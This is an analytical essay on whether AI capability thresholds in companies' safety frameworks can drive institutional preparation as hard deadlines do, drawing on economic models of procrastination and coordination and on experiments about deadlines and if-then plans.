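# Can capability thresholds mobilize institutions the way hard deadlines do?

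## What deadlines and capability thresholds ask of an institution

A deadline is a calendar date, known in advance, by which someone must finish something. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system at which a stated response is due, regardless of when the system reaches it. Both can serve as forcing functions, which are commitments that make an organization do work it would otherwise put off. Since 2023, several leading AI companies have built their safety policies around thresholds, promising stronger protections or a halt once their models can do certain dangerous things. It is far from obvious that a promise without a date can motivate as much effort as a deadline can.

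The programmers who repaired computers before the year 2000 knew their deadline, and so did their managers and governments. Nobody could know in advance when a model from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability set in the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. In summer 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out that level in a new model. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding: with the right tools and access, the model, Astra, could discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

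### The parts of an if-then commitment

Capability thresholds usually come inside a promise called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had asked for much the same in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It also asked for accountability, meaning some way for outsiders to check that a company keeps to its policy and does not change it in a rush.

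Both documents use the example of a model that can coach a beginner through making a biological weapon. Karnofsky calls the dangerous ability the tripwire capability. In his version, the model's advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His footnotes roughly describe this person as having a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and put the chance of success above 10 percent.

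The companies' wording is looser. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set its threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's threshold was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two competent biologists could disagree about whether the same test results showed meaningful help.

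Then someone has to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. In the ideal experiment, testers would recruit people who fit the description, give some of them the model and the rest only search engines and textbooks, and see who managed to make a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties but use a harmless organism. They can have a human expert play the part of the AI in a chat channel, then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. Most often, at least in 2024, they asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

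Those simple tests are informative mainly when the model does badly, because a model that fails a biology quiz probably cannot coach a beginner, but passing doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. One such test would have the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model does well on that, he argues, no practical test remains that could show whether the danger is real, and the developer should arguably act as if it is. A policy can also include a buffer, so that the developer must respond when tests suggest the model is near the tripwire.

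In the example, the developer must then adopt two safeguards. It may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second safeguard matters because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The commitment is more than a list of tasks because it includes a promise to delay. If the developer cannot manage both safeguards, it should neither release the model nor even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

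Most proposals then weaken the commitment with an escape clause, which can let a developer's judgment about competitors override its judgment about danger. METR's text allowed a developer to continue if it judged the risk from rivals' continued progress unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. The sample wording in the Carnegie Endowment primer is shorter. It lets a developer stop adhering if someone who does not adhere is close to building more capable models. It includes no similar disclosure requirement, though Karnofsky refers readers to METR for detail.

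Capability thresholds were attractive for political as much as technical reasons. People who expected dangerous AI within a few years and people who expected it much later, or never, could sign the same document. METR pitched the idea both to those who wanted a moratorium and to those who thought it too early to worry. Believers in imminent danger would expect serious protections soon, while skeptics would expect to pay for little beyond some testing. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) extended the idea to governments, calling for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows.

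A capability threshold is a clever compromise, but it is easy to agree to at first because skeptics do not expect to have to act on it. If a model later appears to reach the threshold, the disagreement about whether AI is dangerous can resume as a disagreement about whether that model has crossed it, this time with a product launch at stake.

### Five differences between a date and a threshold

Deadlines and capability thresholds differ in whether anyone knows in advance when they will arrive, whether everyone sees them arrive at the same time, who decides that they have arrived, how hard they are to move, and whether they leave enough time to respond.

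Institutions know in advance when a deadline will arrive, but it is much harder to predict when AI will reach a capability threshold. Karnofsky tried to restrict his list of tripwires to abilities that might emerge relatively soon, such as automating AI research and rapidly discovering new software vulnerabilities, and he still called predicting their arrival a fraught exercise.

A model can also cross a threshold without outsiders knowing, because a dangerous ability may show up first in one company's internal tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, starts by acknowledging that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI laboratories. Invited inspectors see more, but the evidence can still be hard to share and interpret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*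 (2026), inspectors studied how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain how to combine it. A trigger (an event or measured level meant to set off a pre-agreed response) is ambiguous when informed people can disagree in this way about whether it has been met.

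A date arrives without anyone declaring it, but someone has to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and that is usually the company that would bear the burden of responding. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. Law has begun to cover thresholds, but developers still write them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

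A developer that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. Of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight contain conditions for halting development, and all twelve contain provisions for updating the policy. OpenAI's framework required a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also quotes the company as expecting to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when Astra was near that level, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as a "living document", reached its fifth version in February 2026.

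Revising a threshold can be reasonable. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and a revision can tighten a rule as easily as loosen it. But a threshold becomes a moving trigger when a company redefines, raises or drops it just as its model comes near, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or avoiding a commitment. Legislatures postpone dates too, though they generally have to do it in public.

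The last difference, lead time, may matter most. Lead time is the time from deciding to act until the response works. Suppose strong protection for model weights takes *L* months to build, and the buffer gives *B* months of warning before a model reaches the tripwire. If *L* is larger than *B*, the developer must either have started *L* − *B* months before the warning or pause for *L* − *B* months at the tripwire. With a lead time of 24 months and a warning of six months (invented figures), the gap is 18 months. A threshold that trips too late for a useful response is a lagging trigger.

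This is the normal case for if-then commitments. Karnofsky reserves them for risks whose safeguards are expensive or need long preparation, since a developer can apply a quick, cheap fix as soon as a risk looks plausible. The promise to delay would close the gap by holding development back until the safeguards are ready. A developer that will not pause has to start preparing early, and for that it needs a forecast. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a company that predicts its models will have the tripwire capability in *N* years and staffs its safety teams to be ready by then. The forecast gives the company a date to work toward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends choosing an early date, arguing that being caught unprepared is far worse than building tests too soon.

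Calling something a deadline or a threshold doesn't guarantee any of these differences. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites two precise thresholds that use computation as a stand-in for capability: the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. A developer can work out before a training run whether it will cross either one. Some deadlines, meanwhile, are soft. Sixteen companies announced in 2024 that they would produce safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one. A deadline that people can miss with little consequence may have less effect than a threshold backed by a regulator, so the five properties are a better guide in any given case than the name.

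### What would count as mobilization

Mobilization means moving people, money and attention to a task, across departments or organizations, early enough to finish it. Budgets and staff numbers are the easiest signs to look for and the first to appear. Anthropic, for example, reported that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. But a company can hire many people and still be late, so a more demanding measure is whether the work was finished before the deadline or threshold arrived. For dangers that no single organization can contain, another measure is whether several organizations acted together. Publishing a policy does not by itself meet any of these measures.

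Within a single company, only the people in charge need to be convinced that a threshold matters, because they can declare a goal and reassign engineers. Among rivals, a company that delays on its own loses ground to the others, and the escape clauses are meant for that situation. Thresholds could therefore work well inside every company that adopts them and still fail to slow the industry.

The newest proposals address the industry-wide problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic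 that he was eager to work on shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

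Formal models and laboratory experiments can isolate how a date or a threshold changes behavior, but a model proves only what its assumptions imply, and experiments involve small stakes and short horizons. Statistical studies of government agencies and histories of large technical migrations cover real institutions, though agencies with deadlines may differ from the rest in other ways, and there are few comparable migrations. Triggers in banking, pandemics and central banking show what officials did when a measure reached a set level, but AI may not resemble those fields. The record in AI is the most relevant and also the thinnest, since it covers about three years and comes largely from the companies concerned.

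## Formal models of delay and coordination

An organization can fail to prepare for a danger it fully believes in. It may keep putting the work off, wait for its rivals to move first, or leave the work to them because everyone benefits no matter who does it. Economists have modeled each of these failures, and the effect of a known date varies between models. It gets a lone procrastinator to act, but has no effect in a model where rivals wait for each other.

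### Putting off a job

Present bias means giving more weight to immediate costs and benefits than to all later ones. Asked in February, nearly everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. But when April 1 comes, most people would put the work off until April 15. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999), which gives this example, models a person who must do a job exactly once within a fixed number of periods. In each period she either does it or waits. She counts today's costs in full and multiplies everything later by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 1, she has no present bias.

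How long a person delays depends heavily on whether she foresees her own bias. Suppose she must give up one of the next four Saturdays to write a report, and so miss a movie. The movies improve each week, and the losses from missing them are 3, 5, 8 and 13. With no bias, she writes the report on the first Saturday. With β = 0.5, future losses feel half as large. If she doesn't foresee this bias, she waits, because missing next week's movie feels like a loss of 2.5 and missing today's feels like 3. She reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays (5 against 4, then 8 against 6.5) and misses the best movie. O'Donoghue and Rabin call her naive. A "sophisticated" person with the same bias knows that she would wait again on the third Saturday. On the second, she therefore compares a loss of 5 now with a loss of 13 at the end, which feels like 6.5, and writes the report.

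In an invented example, an organization can prepare for a danger at a cost of *c* = 10 or face it unprepared and lose *L* = 200 (*L* is a loss here, not a lead time), with β = 0.7. If the organization knows that the event will come at the end of month 12, it waits through the first eleven months, since paying 10 next month always feels like paying 7. In month 12 it can't wait any longer. Preparing costs 10 and the loss from doing nothing feels like 140, so it prepares, and the delay has done no harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that procrastination may help explain why people set deadlines that punish lateness much more harshly after some date, even when each day of delay does the same damage.

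Their model always has a last period in which the person must do the job, so an event with no date needs an extension. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the coming month given that it has not happened yet. An organization that plans to prepare next month has a chance *h* of losing 200 first and a chance 1 − *h* of paying 10. Both costs lie in the future, so it multiplies both by β, and it waits whenever

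*c* > β[*hL* + (1 − *h*)*c*], or equivalently *c*[1 − β(1 − *h*)] > β*hL*.

At a hazard of 2 percent a month, the left side of the second version is 3.14 and the right side is 2.8, so the organization waits because delay appears to save 0.34. It faces the same numbers every month and keeps waiting until the event arrives, after 50 months on average. It then incurs a loss of 200.

| Monthly hazard | Cost of preparing now | Average cost of waiting a month, then preparing | How that wait feels when β = 0.7 | What the biased organization does |
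|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 11.9 | 8.33 | Waits |
| 2% | 10 | 13.8 | 9.66 | Waits |
| 3% | 10 | 15.7 | 10.99 | Prepares |
| 5% | 10 | 19.5 | 13.65 | Prepares |

The switch comes at *h* = *c*(1 − β)/[β(*L* − *c*)], or about 2.26 percent a month. An organization with no bias prepares immediately at any hazard above zero, because the expected loss from waiting always exceeds 10. So in this model, a date matters only to an organization biased toward the present.

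The result holds only for a naive organization, though. A sophisticated one would wait a month at most, because a two-month delay already feels like a cost of 12.27. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when a job has immediate costs, a bias close to zero can severely harm naive people, whose small delays add up, but can harm sophisticated people only slightly. They think real people are a mixture. Most of us know we tend to be overoptimistic about finishing projects, but we are still overoptimistic about the current one.

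The result also depends on how long a period counts as "now." If the organization decides once a year, when it sets its budget, a monthly hazard of 2 percent becomes a yearly hazard of about 21.5 percent, which is far above the cutoff, so the organization prepares immediately. Raising the loss, *L*, to 2,000 would lower the monthly cutoff to about 0.2 percent, so present bias alone can't easily explain why an organization would neglect a disaster that would destroy it. Present bias explains neglect better when most of the damage would fall on other people.

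A believable warning can prompt preparation as a deadline does. If new evidence raises the organization's estimate of the hazard from 2 percent to 5 percent a month, it prepares at once, even with no date set. But the promise of a warning can also cause delay. Suppose the hazard is 5 percent, and the organization acquires a test that gives timely warning four times in five. The event would find it unprepared only in the remaining fifth of cases, so it treats the hazard as 1 percent and waits. When the event comes, it loses 10 if the test worked and 200 if it didn't, an average of 48. Without the test, it would have prepared at once and lost 10. Developers that rely on imperfect capability tests could end up worse off in the same way.

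These calculations also assume that preparation takes effect immediately. In practice, even with a known deadline, an organization that waits until the last moment will finish on time only if it does not underestimate how long the work takes. If the work takes 24 months and the organization expects it to take 18, it will start 18 months before the deadline and finish six months late.

With no date, a long lead time also weakens the reason to start. At a monthly hazard of 3 percent, the organization would prepare at once if the protection were instant. With a 24-month lead time, there is a 52 percent chance that the event will come before the protection is ready, so starting today adds less safety. Putting off the expense for a month feels like a saving of 3.2, while the extra month of exposure feels like a loss of only 2.0. The organization therefore waits, although without the bias it would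 still start at once.

A sophisticated organization has a reason to bind itself in advance because it foresees that it will be tempted later, while a naive one sees no need because it expects to behave well anyway. So when a company signs an if-then commitment, outsiders can't tell from the signature alone whether it is guarding against its own future temptation or expects the promise to be easy to keep.

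### Waiting for everyone else

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models traders who know that a stock is overpriced and could end the bubble by selling together, but keep holding it. The price rises above what the stock is worth at a random moment. Traders find out one after another, and none knows whether she is early or late. The price collapses only when enough of them have sold, because overexcited investors buy up the shares until then. Each trader wants to sell just before the crash, since she misses further growth if she sells too soon and loses her gains if she sells too late. She therefore sells when the chance of an imminent crash, multiplied by the size of the fall, exceeds the extra growth she would give up.

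Some invented figures show how long this can last. Suppose the news takes 24 months to reach every trader, half of them must sell to burst the bubble, and the price outgrows the stock's true value by 5 percent a month. Suppose also that, before the bubble began, its chance of starting was about 1 percent a month. After a year, enough traders know to burst the bubble, but under the model's equilibrium formula each trader holds on for another 4.7 months after finding out. The crash therefore comes almost 17 months after the bubble began, when the excess over true value makes up 57 percent of the price. A trader about to sell then sees a crash risk of about 8.8 percent a month. Since a crash would wipe out 57 percent of the price, her expected loss from holding on is about 5 percent a month, which cancels the gain from further growth.

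A trader can know about the bubble without knowing that others know. In the example, half the traders know after 12 months, but it takes 24 months before half know that half know, and each further layer takes another 12 months. The bubble never becomes common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, used a version closer to an AI company's situation. Here the mispricing doesn't grow, but a trader who bets against it pays a holding cost until enough others join. A laboratory that slowed down before its rivals would likewise lose ground every month until they slowed down too. In the model, traders wait longer when holding costs are higher or news of the mispricing spreads more slowly, and they wait less when the mispricing is larger.

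In the 2003 model, traders can agree on a day to sell, such as Friday, April 13, 2001, but this doesn't change the outcome. Only some of them can get out before the crash, so anyone who expected a mass sale on Friday would sell slightly earlier, and the plan would fail. Unpredictable public events can synchronize traders because they cannot time their sales to come just before them. Such an event doesn't have to carry any information about the stock, as long as traders expect each other to react.

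The traders must still decide which events to react to. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that traders reacted to trade figures in the 1980s but ignored them in the late 1990s, when they closely followed the statements of Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Synchronized selling can also fail. If too few traders have learned of the bubble when the event occurs, the price holds and everyone concludes that the bubble is younger than they feared. Even traders who had already sold then buy back in, so the failed sell-off temporarily strengthens the bubble.

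This does not count much against deadlines for preparation. An organization that repairs its computers early takes nothing away from one that repairs them later, so nobody needs to act just before the others. It is more worrying for a joint pause in AI development, because each laboratory would gain by stopping slightly after its rivals.

When people want to act together, a date has an advantage over a capability threshold. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Terminal, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. A calendar date makes a good one because it means the same thing to everyone. People interpret a threshold such as "meaningful assistance" to a novice making a weapon differently,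 and a private test result can't be a focal point for people who never see it.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applied the idea of common knowledge to AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10 percent of the time. Five of eight groups of three real students didn't react. Yudkowsky attributed this to each person trying to look calm while checking whether the others were calm. He argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that when an alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that they won't look foolish if they leave.

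He expected no equivalent for AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, quoted his conclusion in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that people could act without an alarm or fail to act until it was too late to help much. He also argued that anyone who proposed to wait should have a schedule. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in 30 years, a serious person who did nothing today would at least have planned what to start and when, and he considered anyone without such a plan to be procrastinating.

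Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, doubted that the world needs a single alarm. Climate change, the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and COVID don't seem to have had one moment when worry became respectable, yet people took precautions against all of them. Evidence and social permission can accumulate gradually, and people can also try to build alarms deliberately. A commenter on the LessWrong version of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that Grace had conceded the important point. If natural alarms are rare, common knowledge has to come from somewhere else, and creating it takes a lot of resources.

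Grace's examples show that institutions can start to act without an alarm, but not that they act quickly enough, which is harder when lead times are long. People also need practice responding to artificial alarms. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, and suggested that society might need similar training for advances in AI. A recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Warning shots*, argues that large jumps in ability now arrive from month to month, so casual readers of the headlines see only steady progress. If so, a developer's public announcement that a model has crossed a threshold may synchronize people better than the advance itself, provided they expect one another to respond.

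### Paying toward a shared total

Some dangers can be reduced only if many parties contribute. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) asked whether the fear of crossing a climate threshold could make countries cut their emissions. He found that this depended on whether they knew where the threshold was.

An example with ten players shows why. Each player loses 15 unless the group contributes enough units. Each unit costs its giver 0.1, and nobody can give more than 20 units. If everyone knows the group needs 100 units, everyone giving 10 is an equilibrium, meaning no player gains by changing course alone. A player who gave nothing would save 1 and lose 15. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player's 20 units can't reach 100. The players only have to agree on the better outcome, since nobody gains by cheating once they do.

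If the required total is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, the average is still 100, but no particular unit is decisive. Each unit raises the chance of success by 1 in 200, which is worth 0.075 to the giver and 0.75 to the group. Since a unit costs the giver 0.1, self-interested players give nothing, and each loses 15. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because giving their full 20 units would have cost them only 2 each and removed the danger.

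In Barrett's own, richer model, countries' costs rise the more they cut emissions, and they also benefit from slowing gradual climate change. Uncertainty about the threshold weakens each country's incentive to act much more than it weakens the collective case for action. In one calculation, 20 countries must cut emissions by 600 units to avoid a catastrophe, and they can coordinate on doing so if each would lose at least 421 in the catastrophe. If the threshold may lie anywhere from 550 to 650, that loss has to reach 2,364 before they can coordinate even on reducing the risk. For a range of 500 to 700, it has to reach 4,728. If the countries cooperated fully, the loss that would justify removing the risk entirely would rise only from 50 with a known threshold to 78 for the narrower range and 113 for the wider one.

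Players can still cooperate when the threshold is slightly uncertain. In the ten-player example, giving enough to cover the whole range of possible thresholds becomes an equilibrium again once that range is narrower than 150 units, because each unit is then worth more than 0.1 to the player who gives it. Barrett and Dannenberg derived a similar dividing line between success and failure, and their laboratory experiments strongly supported it.

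Uncertainty about the size of the loss hinders coordination much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If players care about averages, a loss that may be 5 or 25 motivates them as much as a certain loss of 15. Barrett's example is the year 2000 computer problem, where everyone knew the threshold but not how bad the failures would be. The theory predicts that coordination would succeed there whether or not the danger was real. The effort made before 2000 is therefore weak evidence that institutions would respond as well to a danger whose threshold is uncertain.

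Coordination in Barrett's model also depends on a treaty that punishes defectors without an outside enforcer. In his example, six players have €40 each and must raise €120 together, or they will probably lose whatever they have left. The treaty asks each player for €20. If one withdraws, the other five give only €84 in total, and the player who withdrew must either pay the missing €36 or probably lose the €40. Either way, that player can expect to end up with €4, compared with €20 for staying in. The threat works because everyone knows exactly how much is missing, which they wouldn't know if the threshold were uncertain.

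Barrett jokingly noted that a doomsday machine would solve the problem if it were certain to cause a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a stated concentration. Governments can instead set a limit themselves and attach a large penalty to crossing it. His example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose trade restrictions made joining worthwhile for each country once others had joined. A legal limit on AI could work similarly even if nobody knew where the real danger began, but only if developers could tell whether they had crossed it. An ambiguous capability test would make them uncertain again about where the threshold was.

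The analogy with AI is also imperfect because the outcome in Barrett's model depends on countries' combined cuts, whereas a single AI developer might cross a dangerous threshold however much restraint the others showed. His threshold also concerns how much countries must do, and the model treats perhaps a century of decisions as a single period. It therefore can't show how institutions would respond if they knew what they had to do but not when.

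### What the models leave out

All three models treat an institution as a single decision-maker with stable preferences, but a ministry or an AI company has no single β. It may act as if it had one because its managers expect to leave before the danger arrives, or because this year's budget is tight, and those problems need different remedies. The people who make sacrifices for safety are also different from those who benefit. For example, a research division may have to give up computing time for protections that mainly benefit people who work elsewhere or members of the public.

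Both models also simplify how information reaches the people who act on it. Barrett's countries all share the same knowledge, and each of Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders can act as soon as she learns something. Inside an organization, the person who learns something often can't act on it. Schwenkenbecher (2021) observes that poor communication structures can leave members with partial and uneven knowledge, so they make badly informed decisions. For example, a testing team may be sure that an AI model is dangerous while the board is still hearing that the results are mixed.

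Institutions also have tools that the models leave out. In the models, the procrastinating organization decides again every month whether to prepare. A real organization can fund the work in a standing budget, so that it continues unless somebody decides to cancel it. It can hire people whose job is to prepare and who will complain if they can't. It can also write a procedure for a particular official to follow when a test comes back positive. None of this requires the institution to care more about the future, but somebody has to set it up before capabilities reach the threshold.

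## Experiments on individuals: deadlines and if-then plans

In the formal models, a known date gets a lone procrastinator to act. Psychologists and economists have tested this by giving people dull work and varying when it was due, and deadlines have helped less than most people would expect. If-then plans, in which someone decides beforehand what to do when a particular situation arises, have a much better record. But the situations in those studies can be as simple as getting out of the shower, and an AI company may find a capability threshold harder to recognize.

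### Imposed and self-chosen deadlines

The best-known experiments on deadlines come from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In the first experiment, 99 professionals taking a semester-long course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each had to write three short papers. One section of 48 students had evenly spaced deadlines. The 51 students in the other section chose their own deadlines and would lose 1 percent of a paper's grade for each day it was late. The safest choice was the last day of class for all three papers, since early work earned neither feedback nor extra credit, but only 27 percent chose it. On average, students set their first deadline about 42 days before the end of the course, so many of them apparently knew that they procrastinated and would risk a penalty to control it.

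The students who set their own deadlines didn't choose them very well. Their papers averaged 85.7, against 88.8 in the section with imposed deadlines, and they also did worse on a final project due on the same day for everyone (77 against 86). The difference between the sections shrank by more than half when Ariely and Wertenbroch counted only the students who had spaced their own deadlines about evenly. But the researchers had assigned whole sections to the two conditions, so any other difference between the sections could have produced the gap.

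Their second experiment randomly assigned 60 people to three deadline schedules. Each person proofread three meaningless texts with 100 planted errors apiece, earning 10 cents for each error found and losing $1 for each day late. One group had a deadline every seven days, another chose its own dates, and the third had only a final deadline after 21 days. The people with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors and had the shortest delays, while those with only a final deadline found the fewest errors and had the longest delays. The group with evenly spaced deadlines also reported working for 84 minutes, compared with 51 minutes for the group with only a final deadline.

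This second result did not replicate. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated the proofreading experiment and found that deadlines made a negligible difference to performance. According to the study's 2024 manuscript, 120 people took part, 40 in each group, for twice the original pay. Fifty-one never submitted even the first text, and the group with imposed deadlines submitted the fewest. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of the original size, but could have missed a small one.

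In the manuscript, the replicators also questioned the original data, which Ariely had shared. All 60 original participants finished all three texts. In the new data, people who found many errors in one text nearly always found many in the others, as one would expect. This pattern was weak or absent in the original data, which the replicators called a lack of robustness. The published article's abstract mentions only the patterns in the new data.

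Deadlines did not help in the experiment reported in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020). Bisin and Hyndman paid students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words in their own time. One group of 81 students had a week to finish a single list, and another 197 had two weeks to finish three. A student who missed a deadline earned nothing for that list.

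Among the students with three lists, those with only the final deadline completed 47.0 percent of their lists, compared with 40.6 percent for those with evenly spaced deadlines and 36.8 percent for those who could set their own. Only the difference between the final-deadline group and the group that could set its own deadlines was statistically significant. With a single list, students who could set an earlier deadline did better than those who couldn't (57.1 against 45.6 percent), but that difference could easily be chance.

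The imposed deadlines did produce a burst of work just before each date. By then, students with deadlines had completed at least as many of the first two lists as students without intermediate deadlines. But students without them could keep working, and they eventually completed more. Many students with a deadline started close to it, made a mistake and ran out of time to find it. Those who gave up on one list rarely attempted the next. They had underestimated the work, and a strict deadline made the consequences worse.

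Bisin and Hyndman also used survey answers to estimate which students were biased toward the present. Those students put off a single list, but were no slower than the other students when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman think that repeated tasks prompt people to control themselves. If that is right, a series of modest capability thresholds might work better than one distant threshold. The finding depends, however, on a rough measure of present bias.

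The two studies that found no benefit are probably not independent, because the replication manuscript refers to Bisin and Hyndman's argument as its authors' own. Even so, they leave little experimental evidence that intermediate deadlines help people get more work done. They are less informative about whether having a deadline is better than having none, because every participant in all of these experiments had a final deadline.

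### Short, long and missing deadlines

A few experiments have tested having no deadline at all. For *Procrastination and the non-monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2022) wrote to 3,276 people on the New Zealand electoral roll, offering to give $10 to charity for each person who completed a five-minute online survey. A third of the letters gave a deadline of about a week, a third gave about a month, and the rest gave no deadline.

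Letters with no deadline got the most responses. Knowles and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Tversky and Shafir (1992) offered students $5 to complete a long questionnaire, and the students with no deadline were the least likely to return it. In a third experiment, Taubinsky (2014) compared short and long deadlines for completing a survey.

| Task | Short deadline | Long deadline | No deadline |
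|---|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire, $5 to the student (Tversky and Shafir) | 60% (5 days) | 42% (3 weeks) | 25% |
| Online survey (Taubinsky) | 59% (2 days) | 42% (3 weeks) | Not tested |
| Five-minute survey, $10 to charity (Knowles and colleagues) | 6.6% (1 week) | 5.5% (1 month) | 8.3% |

The New Zealand gap between a week and a month is only 11 responses, which chance could easily produce. Knowles and colleagues report the gap as significant, but their regression groups the data into three mailings, too few for a reliable test. The evidence that no deadline works better than a month is stronger. The difference came mostly from prompt replies. When the letter gave no deadline, 41 people answered within three days, compared with 21 when it gave them a month. Only three people answered after more than a month, so hardly anyone remembered the letter late. Knowles and colleagues suggest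 that people took the month as permission to procrastinate.

They offer two possible reasons why their result differs from Tversky and Shafir's. The letter may have served as a reminder, and people may interpret a missing deadline differently when someone else benefits. The length of the task may also matter, because a long questionnaire is easier to put aside than a five-minute survey that people can complete as soon as they open the letter. Building strong protection for model weights is much more like the long questionnaire, so the New Zealand result only weakly supports leaving out a date.

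Taubinsky's experiment also tested reminders, which raised completion by 31 percentage points with the long deadline and by 15 points with the short one, bringing both to nearly three-quarters. A well-timed reminder almost eliminated the advantage of the shorter deadline. This is encouraging for capability thresholds, because a company can schedule reminders even when it can't set the date when a model will reach the threshold. Regular model tests and board reviews could serve as these reminders.

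Zhu, Bagchi and Hock (2019), in *The Mere Deadline Effect*, also found that people with longer deadlines inferred that their goal was more difficult, even when the length revealed nothing about the task, and planned to commit more time and money. Zhu and colleagues think this effect could help with goals whose cost people usually underestimate, such as saving for retirement. It could also make people procrastinate more or give up. A company facing a threshold with no date has no such cue about the size of the job, so it has to estimate its budget from the work itself.

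The year in which a deadline falls also affects how soon people act. In an experiment that PsyPost described, people had the same amount of time to open an account, but more of them opened it immediately when the deadline was in December than when it was in January. They seem to have treated a deadline in the current year as part of the present. A capability threshold has no set date, so managers can keep postponing the work to the next year.

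### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced the term *implementation intention* in 1993 for a plan of the form "if situation Y arises, I will do Z to reach goal X." A goal such as getting more exercise leaves open when and how to pursue it. The plan adds a cue and a response, as in "if it is 5 p.m. on Monday, I will jog home from work."

People often fail to do what they intend. In a review of health behavior that Gollwitzer and Sheeran cite in *Implementation Intentions*, people acted on their intentions only 53 percent of the time. Some forget or miss the right moment, and others have second thoughts, especially if the drawbacks are immediate and the benefits distant. In one study, 31 percent of women invited to a cervical cancer screening failed to make an appointment despite strong intentions to attend.

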